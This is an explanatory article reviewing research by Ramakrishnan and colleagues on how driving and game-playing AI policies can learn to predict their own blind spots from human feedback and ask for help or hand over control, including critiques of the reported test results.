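The estimates can be wrong even when q is fixed at zero. Suppose the car has ten observations with 50 labels each, and one of them has a single objection. One explanation is that 10% of observations are blind spots with a 2% objection rate. Another is that all ten are blind spots with a rate of one in 500, and the only objection fell where it did by chance. The second explanation fits slightly better, so the algorithm would gradually move towards marking every observation as a blind spot unless something stopped it early. If the same observation had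 five objections, chance would be a poor explanation, and the estimates would settle near 10% for both the share and the rate. The algorithm learns how common objections are in blind spots mainly from repeated objections under the same observation, which rare dangers seldom produce.

### From labelled observations to the rest of the map

For every observation the car has encountered, the algorithm outputs the more likely label, "safe" or "blind spot", and its confidence in that label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues then train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort observations through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the nearest vehicle is longer than five metres. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data. The forest's score for an observation is the share of trees that label it "blind spot". The forest can also score observations the car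 has never encountered.

Each training example counts in proportion to its confidence. A proven blind spot has a weight of 1. In the illustration, an observation with 50 approvals is labeled safe with a weight of 0.961, and one with only five approvals is labeled safe with a weight of 0.909. A barely tested observation therefore influences the forest almost as much as one tested ten times as often. The 36 undetected blind spots among the 1,000 observations also enter the training data as safe.

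Han and colleagues recommend keeping the probabilities instead of choosing the more likely label. They found that a classifier trained on probabilities did better than one trained on labels drawn at random according to those probabilities, which did better than one trained on majority votes. The car could keep the probabilities by entering each observation twice, once as a blind spot and once as safe, with each entry weighted by its probability. An observation with 50 approvals would be a blind spot with a weight of 0.039 and safe with a weight of 0.961. This would preserve the small chance that the observation is a blind spot, and such chances could add up across many similar-looking observations.

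Blind spots are usually rare, so a forest can be accurate without finding any. If ten observations in 1,000 are blind spots, a classifier that calls everything safe is right 99% of the time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore oversample the blind spots, repeating them in the training data until both classes are the same size. In a list with 10% blind spots, each would appear about nine times. Ignoring the blind spots then lowers the forest's accuracy on the training data as much as ignoring the safe observations would. But the copies add no new information. If the only example is a big white car in the left lane, the forest can't learn from nine copies whether size, colour or lane was the warning sign.

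The researchers choose the forest's settings, such as the depth of its trees, by trying random combinations. They divide the training data into three parts, train on two and test on the third, and rotate until each part has served as the test. The winning combination has the highest average F1 score. This score combines precision, the share of flagged observations that are blind spots, with recall, the share of blind spots that the forest flags:

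F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A forest that flags nothing scores zero, however many safe observations it gets right. The car has no access to the true labels, so this score measures agreement with the labels from Dawid-Skene. If Dawid-Skene has wrongly marked an ambulance observation as safe, the forest scores higher for repeating the mistake.

### Where to draw the line

Oversampling makes the forest's scores too high, because the forest learned from data in which half the examples were blind spots. To compensate, Ramakrishnan and colleagues set aside 30% of the data before the final training. They try different thresholds on this held-out data and pick the one that flags the same share of observations as blind spots as Dawid-Skene estimated. With 1,000 observations and an estimated share of 10%, they would hold out 300 and set the threshold between the 30th and 31st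 highest scores.

The car flags the observations that the forest ranks highest, and the threshold sets how many. The threshold doesn't adjust the scores, so the car can't use them directly as probabilities. If blind spots make up 10% of observations (α = 0.1) and the forest's scores are accurate probabilities for the balanced data, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of only 10%, and a score of 0.9 to 50%. The conversion multiplies the odds implied by the score by α / (1 − α), which is one ninth here.

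The threshold depends on the estimated share of blind spots, so an error in that estimate affects every later decision. In the Catcher game, when the overseer always made the best move, the algorithm separated observations with no mismatches from all the others. It therefore classified safe observations where the overseer had merely chosen a better move as blind spots, which made the program cautious. When the overseer picked any acceptable move at random, the algorithm separated blind spots from safe observations much better but underestimated the share of blind spots. The threshold was then too high, so the program asked for help too rarely, and more labels made this worse.

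Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest using both kinds of demonstration. In their trial, a third of the program's labels came from an overseer who made the best moves, and the program used these to make the cautious estimate of the share. It used the other two thirds, from the more varied overseer, to work out which observations were blind spots. On a road, this would mean asking somebody to drive as well as possible for a while and then only acceptably, which is harder to arrange than in a game.

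### How many encounters it takes

Aggregating labels doesn't help if the car never meets an ambulance during supervised driving. If one in a thousand big white vehicles is an ambulance, the chance of seeing at least one in n encounters is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance reaches 95% at n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 labelled encounters, which is the earlier figure of about 3,000. A car that passed 20 big white vehicles a day would need about 150 days. If the overseer failed to react to one ambulance in seven, the required number of encounters would rise to about 3,500.

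The forest usually needs several examples of ambulances before it can generalise to other distances and lanes. A 95% chance of meeting at least ten ambulances requires about 15,700 encounters, or more than two years at 20 a day. A fleet of cars could pool their encounters, as long as they all use the same policy and represent what they see in the same way.

Supervised driving could also concentrate on places where the danger is common. Near a hospital where one big white vehicle in twenty is an ambulance, 59 encounters with such vehicles give a 95% chance of seeing at least one ambulance. But this only helps with dangers that somebody already suspects. For the rest, the car depends on ordinary driving, where they appear much less often.

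### When asking for help is worth it

Once the model is running, the car asks for help whenever an observation's score is above the threshold. But the probability that an observation is a blind spot differs from the probability that the car is about to make a mistake. After one reliable objection, "big white car alongside" is certainly a blind spot, but if one such vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, driving on is still acceptable in an average of 999 of the next 1,000 encounters.

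The chance r of a mistake in the current encounter is the probability that the observation is a blind spot, multiplied by how often the car's action is unacceptable in that blind spot. When objections are reliable, the algorithm's estimate of p gives an average for that frequency. In the illustration with a 2% rate, an observation with one objection has a 2% chance of a mistake per encounter. With no objections, the chance is about 0.18% after five approvals and about 0.08% after 50.

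Whether to ask then depends on what a mistake costs, L, and what a request costs, c. If the car drives on, its expected loss is r × L. If it asks, and the human answers correctly and in time, it loses only c. Asking therefore pays when

r × L > c, or equivalently r > c / L

In the earlier example, the car loses 100 points for failing to yield to an ambulance. If it loses 1 point for asking, it should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 1%. Where one big white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, the chance is 0.1%, so the car should drive on without asking, even though the observation is certainly a blind spot. Near the hospital, one in twenty is an ambulance, so the chance is 5% and the car should ask every time.

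If a mistake loses 1,000 points instead, the car should ask whenever the chance is above 0.1%. In the illustration, it would ask at an observation with five approvals but not at one with 50. At 10,000 points, it should ask even where only one vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance. In each case, the ratio of the penalty for a mistake to the penalty for asking determines how many needless requests are reasonable. The share of observations that are blind spots, which sets the threshold in the published method, affects this rule only through r.

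Skipping the aggregation might even be an advantage for this decision. One of the comparison methods in the 2018 and 2020 papers trains the classifier on every raw label. If the same observation received 49 approvals and one objection, a classifier trained this way without oversampling would learn a value near 2%, which is the chance of a mistake. It would still need enough encounters to estimate such a small probability well. If the labels came from unreviewed demonstrations, it would instead learn how often drivers act differently from the car.

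Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers give equal weight to missing a blind spot and to asking unnecessarily. They note that the threshold could be shifted where mistakes are worse than requests, but leave how to weigh the two to future work. A full version of the rule would also count what the car learns from asking, since every answer gives it another label. When the car has few labels, this could make a request worthwhile even if r × L is slightly below c.

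## How well did the method work in tests?

In 2018 and 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two altered video games rather than a car. A program played the overseer, so no human gave feedback or answered requests for help. Each game reproduces the ambulance problem on a small scale, with two objects that look the same to the trained program but call for different actions.

### Two games with a hidden danger

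In Catcher, fruit falls straight down the screen at a constant speed, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom to catch it. The program receives the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions. During training, it earns more points the closer the paddle is to the spot under the fruit, so it learns to head for every fruit.

In the "real" version of the game, the left half works as it did in training, but on the right, each fruit has a fixed chance of being bad. The scoring for bad fruit is reversed, so the paddle earns more the further away it is and loses 100 points when directly underneath. None of the program's three numbers indicates whether a fruit is bad, so the paddle moves towards both kinds.

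In Flappy Bird, a bird flies through gaps between upper and lower pipes. The program receives the heights of both pipes and of the bird, the bird's velocity, and its distance from the pipes. It can make the bird flap, or do nothing and let gravity pull the bird down. In training, it gets 10 points for passing a pipe, loses 10 for crashing, and gets 0.1 points whenever the bird is above a certain height. It learns to fly high and swoop down when a gap is low.

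In the "real" version, pipes are either steel or copper. Steel pipes work as before, but copper pipes near the ground can cause a strong wind, so the bird should approach them low. It gets 0.1 points for flying low there and loses 100 for flying high. The program gets no information about the material, so it flies high at both kinds. As with the ambulance, more practice wouldn't help in either game.

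The overseer's verdicts came from a second program that could perceive the hidden feature. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had it learn an action value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in real state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. The loss from an action is how far its value falls short of that of the best action, a*:

loss = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)

If the best move is worth 40 points and staying still is worth 38, for example, staying still has a loss of 2. The strict overseer would object to staying still, but the lenient one would object only if the cut-off δ were 2 or lower.

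These values also let the researchers work out which observations really were blind spots and check the blind-spot model's predictions against them, which nobody can do on a road. But which observations count as blind spots depends on the overseer, so a lower score with the lenient one doesn't mean that the model got worse at the same task.

### Was aggregating the labels worth it?

The researchers first compared Dawid-Skene with two simpler options, taking a majority vote on each observation and training the classifier on every raw label without aggregation. They used only feedback with action mismatches, because its noise is the hardest to remove. They ran each comparison 25 times with different numbers of labels. They scored the models on observations that the overseer had already labelled, using an F1 score that gave more weight to observations the program visits often.

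When the labels came from randomly chosen states, Dawid-Skene did much better than both alternatives, whether the overseer was strict or lenient. The majority vote marked most observations as safe, and training on the raw labels gave a poor estimate of the share of blind spots.

All three did worse with demonstrations. Dawid-Skene still did well against the others when the overseer was strict, but with a lenient overseer it only matched the majority vote, though both were much better than raw labels. This matters for driving because demonstrations from a tolerant driver are probably the easiest feedback to collect. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the tie to the many safe observations that had produced mismatches, which an algorithm without any true labels couldn't fully sort out.

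The comparison leaves out corrections, where a single objection is enough to identify a blind spot with or without Dawid-Skene. The algorithm could help there only through how it treats observations without an objection, and neither paper measures how much this helps.

### Which feedback found the blind spots

After choosing Dawid-Skene, the researchers compared the five kinds of feedback in Catcher. They scored each model separately on "seen" observations, which the overseer had labelled, and on "unseen" ones, where the model had to generalise. The table gives the F1 scores.

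| Feedback | Strict overseer, seen | Strict overseer, unseen | Lenient overseer, seen | Lenient overseer, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states with verdicts | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states with action mismatches | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations with action mismatches | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations with a review | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |

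The biggest differences in score came from where the labels were collected. With a lenient overseer, the score on unseen observations was 0.833 when mismatches came from random states and 0.274 when they came from demonstrations. With a strict overseer, the scores were 0.993 and 0.477. The labels had the same kinds of noise in both cases, and only the choice of states differed. The method can therefore cope with contradictory labels when they cover the whole game evenly, but it can't make up for missing labels in dangerous states. A real car couldn't collect labels evenly on the road, so the high scores in the table depend on data it wouldn't have.

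Cleaner labels helped much less, and with a lenient overseer they didn't help at all. Replacing mismatches with verdicts lowered the score on unseen observations from 0.833 to 0.700 for random states and from 0.274 to 0.152 for demonstrations. The score for demonstrations fell because the review left very few objections, so the algorithm underestimated the share of blind spots and the classifier had hardly any examples to learn from. The researchers don't explain the drop for random states.

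Corrections did best among the kinds of feedback a person could realistically give, but only when the overseer was lenient. With a strict overseer, corrections scored about the same as demonstrations.

Even the F1 score of 0.520 for corrections is modest. If precision and recall were equal, the model would find about half of the blind spots, and about half of its warnings would be false alarms. The 0.152 for reviewed demonstrations may be worse than the score of a model that flags every observation. If a share α of observations are blind spots, such a model has a precision of α and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2α / (1 + α). This exceeds 0.152 when blind spots make up more than about 8% of the observations tested.

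### Letting the program ask for help

The researchers also tested whether the blind-spot model could prevent mistakes. The program played the "real" game with its original policy, except when the model flagged an observation. It then asked the overseer for the best action and took it. The researchers compared this program with one that never asked and one that asked at every step.

In Flappy Bird, the results were as follows.

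| Feedback behind the model | Reward, strict overseer | Share of steps with a request | Reward, lenient overseer | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Demonstrations with action mismatches | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Demonstrations with a review | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
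| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |

With a lenient overseer, the model trained on corrections recovered 58% of the difference in score between never asking for help and always asking, and it asked at only 14% of steps. The model trained on unreviewed demonstrations recovered 39% and asked more often. The model trained on corrections still scored 138 points below always asking, which is more than the 100-point penalty for flying high at a copper pipe, one of the mistakes it was meant to prevent.

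The rewards include no penalty for asking, so constant asking looks ideal. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also don't compare the model with a program that asks equally often but at random moments. Some of the improvement might come simply from having an expert choose one action in seven, and without that comparison we can't tell how much comes from asking at the right time.

### Why the reviewed demonstrations failed

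Every change the review made to the labels was correct, but the program still earned less reward than it would have if it had never asked for help.

The overseer's demonstration at a copper pipe started with the bird already flying low. The program would have flapped upwards there, so the first few steps all produced mismatches. In the review, the lenient overseer decided that a single flap would have done no great harm, and the mismatches became approvals. The program therefore no longer requested help at the start of its own flight. It climbed to a height the overseer had never visited, where the model had no labels and gave no warning. The share of steps with a request dropped from 23% to 5%, and the bird flew high past the copper pipes.

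The review did no harm when the overseer was strict, because the early mismatches still counted as objections. Problems arise when each action is judged separately but the danger builds up over several steps, none of which is serious by itself.

This explains why the program did badly, but not fully why it did worse than a program that never asked. Occasionally taking a correct action and then returning to the old policy may have put the bird in positions that neither the overseer nor the program would have reached alone. The difference of 57 points could also be due to chance, since the table of rewards has no error margins. With the strict overseer, the three kinds of feedback differed by up to 51 points, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe their performance as similar. The safest reading is that the reviewed demonstrations gave no protection.

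The researchers report that in Catcher, every kind of feedback led to higher rewards than never asking for help, although they published those rewards only as graphs. The reviewed demonstrations had the same weakness in Catcher.

### How a poor classifier can keep the program safe

In Catcher, training on unreviewed demonstrations from a lenient overseer gave a poor F1 score of 0.274 on unseen observations, compared with 0.520 for training on corrections. Yet the resulting program earned more reward, because it asked for help too early. When the overseer moved the paddle away from a distant bad fruit, the program recorded a mismatch, and the model learned to flag that position. The answer key marks the position as safe, so the warning counts as a false alarm. But when the program asked for help there, the overseer moved the paddle away before it was close enough to make a real mistake.

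The F1 score penalises this behaviour twice. It counts the early warning as an error and the unflagged positions right beside the bad fruit as misses, even though the program no longer reaches them. The model trained on corrections flagged fewer harmless positions and made fewer requests for help. It did worse when a game began with the paddle already near a bad fruit, because it had no labels for those positions.

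On a road, the first program would be like a car that hands over control when a vehicle with a siren is still far behind. It would annoy its driver and score badly in a test of its predictions, but it might have fewer accidents than a car with a more accurate model. A car with a low F1 score may therefore still drive safely. Nor does a high score guarantee safe driving, and the researchers' experiments with an imperfect overseer include an extreme example of this.

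### Imperfect overseers and half-trained programs

In the original tests, demonstrations always consisted of the best possible moves, and the program had fully mastered the simulated game. For the 2020 article, Ramakrishnan and colleagues dropped these assumptions one at a time and then together. Their imperfect overseer chose at random among all acceptable actions, and they stopped training their imperfect program early. The table gives the results in Catcher after 50,000 labels from unreviewed demonstrations. Label accuracy is the share of observations that Dawid-Skene correctly classified as safe or as blind spots.

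| Overseer | Program | Label accuracy | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | Fully trained | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Any acceptable move | Fully trained | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Best moves | Half-trained | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Any acceptable move | Half-trained | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9.0% |

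The algorithm got fewer than half of the labels right with the best demonstrations and 93% right with the more varied ones. The reward nevertheless fell by almost 55 points.

The researchers used a ROC curve to find out what had gone wrong. For every possible threshold, this curve shows the share of blind spots the model flags and the share of safe observations it flags by mistake. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen blind spot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe observation. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The area was 0.60 with the best demonstrations and 0.96 with the varied ones.

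The model trained on varied demonstrations thus ranked the dangers almost perfectly, but its threshold was too high because the share of blind spots had been underestimated. As a result, it did worse than a model that ranked the dangers poorly but led the program to ask often. When the researchers gave both models the true share, which a car wouldn't know, the one trained on varied demonstrations earned much more than the one trained on the best demonstrations.

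The half-trained program requested help at about half of all steps. Its own moves were often poor, so they rarely matched the overseer's. Many safe observations therefore had only mismatches, and the algorithm marked them as blind spots. The frequent requests raised the reward to 53.9, but part of that figure is an artefact of the game. A half-trained paddle doesn't reliably head for the fruit, so it loses fewer points to bad fruit even without help, an advantage a half-trained car would not have.

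These mistakes have different remedies. More training will help a program that moves badly because it needs practice, but only a new feature will help one that can't see the fruit type. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to separate the two. The method uses observations of somebody performing a task to estimate which features they can't see and how often they slip up at random. In one test, a program that couldn't see colour had to collect green objects on a grid and avoid red ones, and 10% of its moves were random. After 100 observed moves, the method gave a 70% probability to the correct answer, that colour alone was missing, but it overestimated the random moves, putting their most likely rate at 40%. When the researchers raised the true rate to 30%, a version of the method that assumed hardly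 any random moves inferred blind spots that the program didn't have.

This method could help engineers decide what to fix, but it needs an observer who already knows every relevant feature and the best action in each state. It also worked on people, who prepared dishes from memory in a kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. Because the participants were the ones with the blind spot, the test doesn't show how well people would do as overseers.

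### Did imperfection improve performance?

In the abstract of their 2020 article, Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that relaxing the two assumptions "helped our models to perform better". Later in the article, they state that relaxing both led to better performance than relaxing either one alone. They attribute this to the half-trained program's higher estimate of the share of blind spots, which makes it ask more and so earn more.

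The paper's figures support this only for the labels. With both assumptions relaxed, label accuracy was 0.944, the highest of the four combinations. The F1 scores were better than in the original setting, but on unseen observations they were worse than with either assumption relaxed alone. The reward fell from 44.9 to 17.7, far below the 53.9 that the half-trained program earned with the best demonstrations. The explanation doesn't fit either, since this program asked at only 9% of steps, the lowest share in the table.

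Two results give the claim some support. The combination earned 27 points more than the fully trained program with the same varied demonstrations. Its reward also fell as the number of labels rose, so it may have compared better with fewer than 50,000 labels. The article's introduction makes a milder claim, that performance was "equivalent – and occasionally better", which could hold under those conditions. But in the setting with the most data, the two imperfections together produced better labels and a worse player.

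The two models with more than 90% of their labels correct earned the lowest rewards, so a car company that checked only label accuracy would have picked the wrong version.

### Spreading objections to what happens next

The 2020 article also describes two attempts to get labels for dangerous situations without entering them. The first takes each objection from a correction and copies it a few steps forward, to observations the program would probably have reached.

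To measure the possible improvement, the researchers let the program play without interruption and collect verdicts in dangerous positions too, which would be unacceptable with a real car. In Catcher, the model trained on these verdicts earned a much higher reward than one trained on ordinary corrections, and spreading the objections produced a similar improvement without the risk. In Flappy Bird, spreading the objections brought the reward closer to that of always asking. The researchers consider a few needless requests an acceptable trade-off.

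A recent experiment suggests that a related idea can work with people and in a setting closer to driving. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) trained cars in the MetaDrive simulator while a human supervised with a game controller. The screen showed the car's predicted path over the next second so that the human could step in before a crash. When the human did, the system assumed they would also prefer their own action to the car's at the next few predicted positions, and trained the car on all of these preferences.

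After 10,000 steps, cars trained this way completed 76% of test drives without help, compared with 46% for the next best method and 95% for the human. The human had to control the car for 2,900 of those steps, compared with 4,900 for the next best method. In a separate test with a trained program in place of the human, leaving out the predicted positions cut the success rate from 81% to 42%. Much of the benefit therefore came from spreading the feedback to those positions.

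Success was highest when each intervention was spread over four steps, or 0.4 seconds, and declined with much longer stretches, because the right response to the current situation may be wrong for a later one. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels only 12 metres in 0.4 seconds. The same limit probably applies to copied objections, but a wrong copy does less harm there because it causes a needless request instead of teaching the car a bad manoeuvre.

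Cai and colleagues also use the feedback to retrain the policy, which works only if the car can perceive the difference between situations that need different actions. Their car had 259 inputs, and they didn't deliberately hide anything from it. The results therefore support spreading feedback, but don't show whether a car can predict its own blind spots. Cai and colleagues also assume that the human always knows and demonstrates the right action, and they ran all their experiments in simulation.

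### Adding corrections to demonstrations

In the second attempt, Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a growing number of corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations. They started with 250 labels from demonstrations in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird.

In Catcher, the F1 score on seen observations improved considerably as the researchers added corrections, and the program earned considerably more reward than with demonstrations alone. The benefits were similar in Flappy Bird. The researchers also spread the objections forward when they measured reward in Catcher, so we can't tell from those results how much the corrections would have achieved without spreading.

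This looks like the most practical arrangement for a car. The car could collect matches and mismatches during months of ordinary driving, then have somebody supervise it for a limited period. The arrangement also does more than the review, because supervised driving leads to new states, while a reviewer only gives a second opinion on states the overseer has already visited.

### From the games to the road

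Some of these findings depend on how the feedback works, so they should apply to cars too. Demonstrations will leave out dangerous situations on the road, as they did in the games, and supervised driving will cover some of them. Since accurate labels coincided with low rewards, a road test would have to count the car's mistakes and requests for help directly.

The scores can't be applied to driverless cars, partly because the games were designed to satisfy the method's central assumption. Bad fruit falls only on the right side of the screen, and the program can see which side a fruit is on, so a visible feature separates the area where blind spots are possible from the area where they aren't. Position doesn't separate them this way on a road, because ambulances can appear on either side.

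Each game also had only one hidden danger. The "unseen" observations were new positions of the same fruit, so the tests show some ability to generalise from one position to another. They don't show whether feedback about ambulances would help with a fire engine, or with a road worker waving traffic into the wrong lane, so a car might need separate feedback for each.

Learning was also easier in the game than it would be on the road. The researchers could collect 50,000 labels while bad fruit kept falling, whereas a car might pass thousands of vans before it met an ambulance. Both papers use a symbol for the frequency of bad fruit and don't give its value. Only three or five numbers describe a game, so the same observation comes up repeatedly, and Dawid-Skene relies on this repetition. For continuous or camera-like inputs, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose grouping similar states before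 combining their labels, but they leave this to future work.

Finally, asking for help was instant and always worked, because the game waited for the overseer, who always gave the best possible action. A car travelling at 30 metres per second can't wait, and the person it asks may be looking elsewhere. Even with a perfect overseer, the useful model that asked for help least often in Flappy Bird did so at 14% of steps. A car that asked as often would need its driver for more than eight minutes of every hour, at scattered moments the driver couldn't predict.

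## What if the human has blind spots too?

The overseers in the game tests could see every hidden danger, and even the imperfect one never chose an unacceptable action. Real drivers have weaknesses too, so in their 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues stopped assuming that the overseer was reliable and asked how a car and a human could share the driving when each is bad at something.

In one example, a car is trained in a simulator that has cars and trucks but no ambulances, and it handles trucks better than a person would. The human knows what to do near an ambulance but is uncomfortable on a highway among large trucks and vans, and so mostly avoids them. Real roads have both ambulances and trucks, but neither the car nor the human can tell where the other is weak, because the human may not realise what the simulator left out and the car has hardly any data on how the human drives near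 trucks.

The car has plenty of experience from the simulator and a limited record of the human's driving. The record contains no rewards, and nobody judges the car's actions, so the method has to compare the two drivers. It produces a separate blind-spot model for each before they share control on a real road. The paper defines blind spots the same way for both, by a loss of reward above the threshold ε.

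### Finding out what the human pays attention to

This version of the method assumes that the car perceives ambulances but learned to ignore them. It first uses the human's driving to find out which of the ignored inputs matter.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a model to predict each of the human's actions from all of the car's inputs. They use logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to score the possible actions. They discard any input with a weight of zero, because it has no influence on the scores. If the human changes lanes whenever an ambulance is close behind, the ambulance inputs should get nonzero weights. The colour of the trees should get a weight of zero, because the human drives the same way past red trees and green ones.

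Some of the remaining inputs only duplicate information the car already uses. For example, a car might judge the distance to the vehicle ahead with a proximity sensor, while the imitation relies on a camera's car detector. If the method counted the detector as something the car had missed, it could mistake every ordinary car ahead for a blind spot.

To remove such duplicates, the researchers train a model to predict the human's actions from the inputs the car already uses plus the candidates from the imitation, and measure its accuracy. They then leave out one candidate at a time and retrain the model. If the best of these smaller sets predicts as well as the original full set, they drop the candidate it leaves out and repeat the process with the rest. They stop when every further removal would lower the accuracy. The remaining candidates are the missing features, which the human seems to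 use and the car does not.

Removing inputs one by one can discard useful ones when several matter only as a group. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this but found that enough useful inputs remained in their tests. Rare dangers might be a bigger problem. If an ambulance is nearby in five of 10,000 recorded moments, removing the ambulance inputs can lower accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. With so few examples, the method could also keep a distracting input by coincidence, such as a red tree that happened to stand where the human pulled over.

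### Deciding who was wrong

The second step is to label situations as safe or as blind spots for each driver. The method assumes the car's policy is the best possible in the simulator, so it labels every state there as safe for the car. For each of these states, the imitation predicts what the human would do, and the car looks up the reward it has learned to expect from that action. Suppose changing lanes near a truck is worth 40 points and staying in the lane is worth −60. If the imitation predicts that the human would stay in the lane, the loss is 100 points, and the state is labeled a human blind spot for any ε below 100.

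The car has no reliable values for the human's demonstrations, because they include situations it never trained on. The method therefore compares the car's action with the one the imitation model predicts for the human. If they match, either driver can act. If they differ, the method checks whether a missing feature, such as a nearby ambulance, is present. If one is, the mismatch counts against the car, because the human seems to be using something the car ignores. Otherwise, it counts as a human error.

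| Where the state comes from | What the comparison shows | Label for the car | Label for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The predicted human action costs little | Safe | Safe |
| Simulator | The predicted human action costs more than ε, as near a truck | Safe | Blind spot |
| Demonstrations | Both would do the same | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstrations | They differ, and a missing feature is present, as near an ambulance | Blind spot | Safe |
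| Demonstrations | They differ, and no missing feature is present | Safe | Blind spot |

The 2018 method treated every unreviewed mismatch as evidence of a blind spot in the car. If the human overtakes a slow van, the 2019 method attributes the mismatch to a blind spot in the human instead. That label can still be wrong, but it no longer counts as evidence that the car has a blind spot near vans.

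Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect mismatches to overstate the danger, since usually only some suboptimal actions are unsafe, and they argue that this makes the hand-offs conservative. That is a good argument if the human is always right, but if the human is fallible, an unnecessary hand-off can cause an accident that the car would have avoided.

The labels for human blind spots in the simulator also depend on a guess about how the human would act in situations missing from their demonstrations. If the demonstrations contain no trucks, the truck inputs are always zero, so the imitation model gives them no weight and predicts that the human will drive as if the truck weren't there. A person who avoids trucks because they find them stressful, but who would brake sensibly behind one, would get the same label as a person who can't cope. Treating a lack of evidence as incompetence is safer than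 assuming competence, but it may give the car control too often.

### How common is each kind of blind spot?

The simulator provides far more data than the demonstrations, so training on both as they stand would distort the models. Suppose the car has a million states from the simulator, 20% of which are human blind spots, and 10,000 from demonstrations, 30% of which are the car's own blind spots. It then has 200,000 examples of human blind spots and only 3,000 of its own. It would learn that blind spots are nearly always the human's, simply because simulated data is easy to produce.

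To correct this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate how common each kind is in the real world. They divide the real world into states where the human has a blind spot (H), states where the car has one (C) and states where neither does (N). The simulator contains no ambulances, so they treat it as made up of H and N only. They treat the demonstrations as made up of C and N only. If h is the share of human blind spots in the simulator and d is the share of the car's blind spots in the demonstrations, then

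h = H / (H + N)

d = C / (C + N)

H + C + N = 1

With h at 20%, H is a quarter of N. With d at 30%, C is three sevenths of N, or about 0.43N. The three shares add up to 1, so 1.68N = 1, and N is about 60%. That makes H about 15% and C about 26%. Both are lower than the original 20% and 30% because each source leaves out part of the real world, so the original percentages are shares of a smaller total.

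The researchers then oversample the training data to match these proportions and train two random forests, one to predict the car's blind spots and the other to predict the human's. In the illustration, the human's blind spots outnumber the car's by 67 to 1 in the raw data, but after oversampling, the car's outnumber the human's by about 1.7 to 1.

The correction depends on each source having a realistic mix of safe and dangerous states. If the human had recorded the demonstrations near a hospital, and 60% of the states were blind spots for the car, the same equations would estimate that 55% of real-world states are blind spots for the car. The car would then hand over control far too often on roads where ambulances are rare.

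### Who gets to act

On the road, the two models give each situation a probability p_a that it is a blind spot for the car and a probability p_h that it is one for the human. The car drives if p_a is less than or equal to p_h, and otherwise the human drives. With an ambulance alongside, p_a might be 0.8 and p_h 0.1, so the human drives. Near a truck, p_a might be 0.05 and p_h 0.7, so the car drives.

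The rule considers only which score is higher, so it can give poor results when both scores are very low or very high. If the car scores 0.02 and the human 0.01, the car hands over control even though either driver would almost certainly be fine. If they score 0.9 and 0.85, it also hands over, although both will probably make a mistake and the car would do better to slow down early. The rule also ignores the cost of a hand-off, which the cost rule for asking includes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose it as a simple way to test the models, and they mention alternatives such as minimizing hand-offs.

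### Tests on a highway and in Catcher

The driving test took place on a simulated three-lane highway, where the car could move left, move right or stay in its lane. The car had 106 inputs. Five gave its own lane, 27 described the nearest cars, 27 the nearest trucks, 27 the nearest ambulances, and 20 described trees. As in the example, the car had never encountered an ambulance and the "human" was bad at driving near trucks.

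The researchers also changed Catcher for this paper. Each fruit now had a size and a colour, and 20 texture inputs served as distractions. The program trained on red and blue fruit that were all the same size, so it learned to ignore size. The "human", another program, trained only on blue fruit, which were large or small, so it never learned what colour meant. Large blue fruit were therefore blind spots for the first program, and small red fruit for the second. Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't mention large red fruit, which both programs might have mishandled.

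They compared their method with the car driving alone, the human driving alone and an "optimal" hand-off. The optimal version learned by practising in the "real" world and collecting rewards there, choosing at each step whether to let the car or the human act. A real team couldn't train it this way without accidents. The researchers published the results as graphs, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

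In both tests, their method earned nearly as much reward as the optimal hand-off and much more than either driver alone. This held as they varied how the blind spots were divided between the car and the human. The method also gave the car more of the driving than the optimal hand-off did. On the highway, rewards fell as the car's blind spots became more common, even when the models predicted them correctly, because sometimes neither driver had a safe move when ambulances surrounded the car.

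Feature selection was essential in the highway test, where trees were green in the simulator and red on real roads. When the researchers used every input instead, the model associated red trees with the car's blind spots. It therefore gave the human control all the time and did only as well as the human driving alone. With feature selection, the method improved as it received more demonstrations, until it matched the optimal hand-off.

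In a further test on the highway, the human also made random mistakes. As these became more frequent, the method's reward fell, but less than the rewards of the methods it was compared with, because it let the car drive wherever both could. It even beat the optimal hand-off, which was no longer optimal because it had been trained with a human who made no random mistakes.

These results show that two drivers with different weaknesses can do better together, and that the car can learn from noisy comparisons how to divide the driving. But the Catcher program that stood in for the human had learned in a world without red fruit, so it ignored colour, just as an imitation trained on its demonstrations would predict. A person's weaknesses are unlikely to follow so directly from what their demonstrations leave out.

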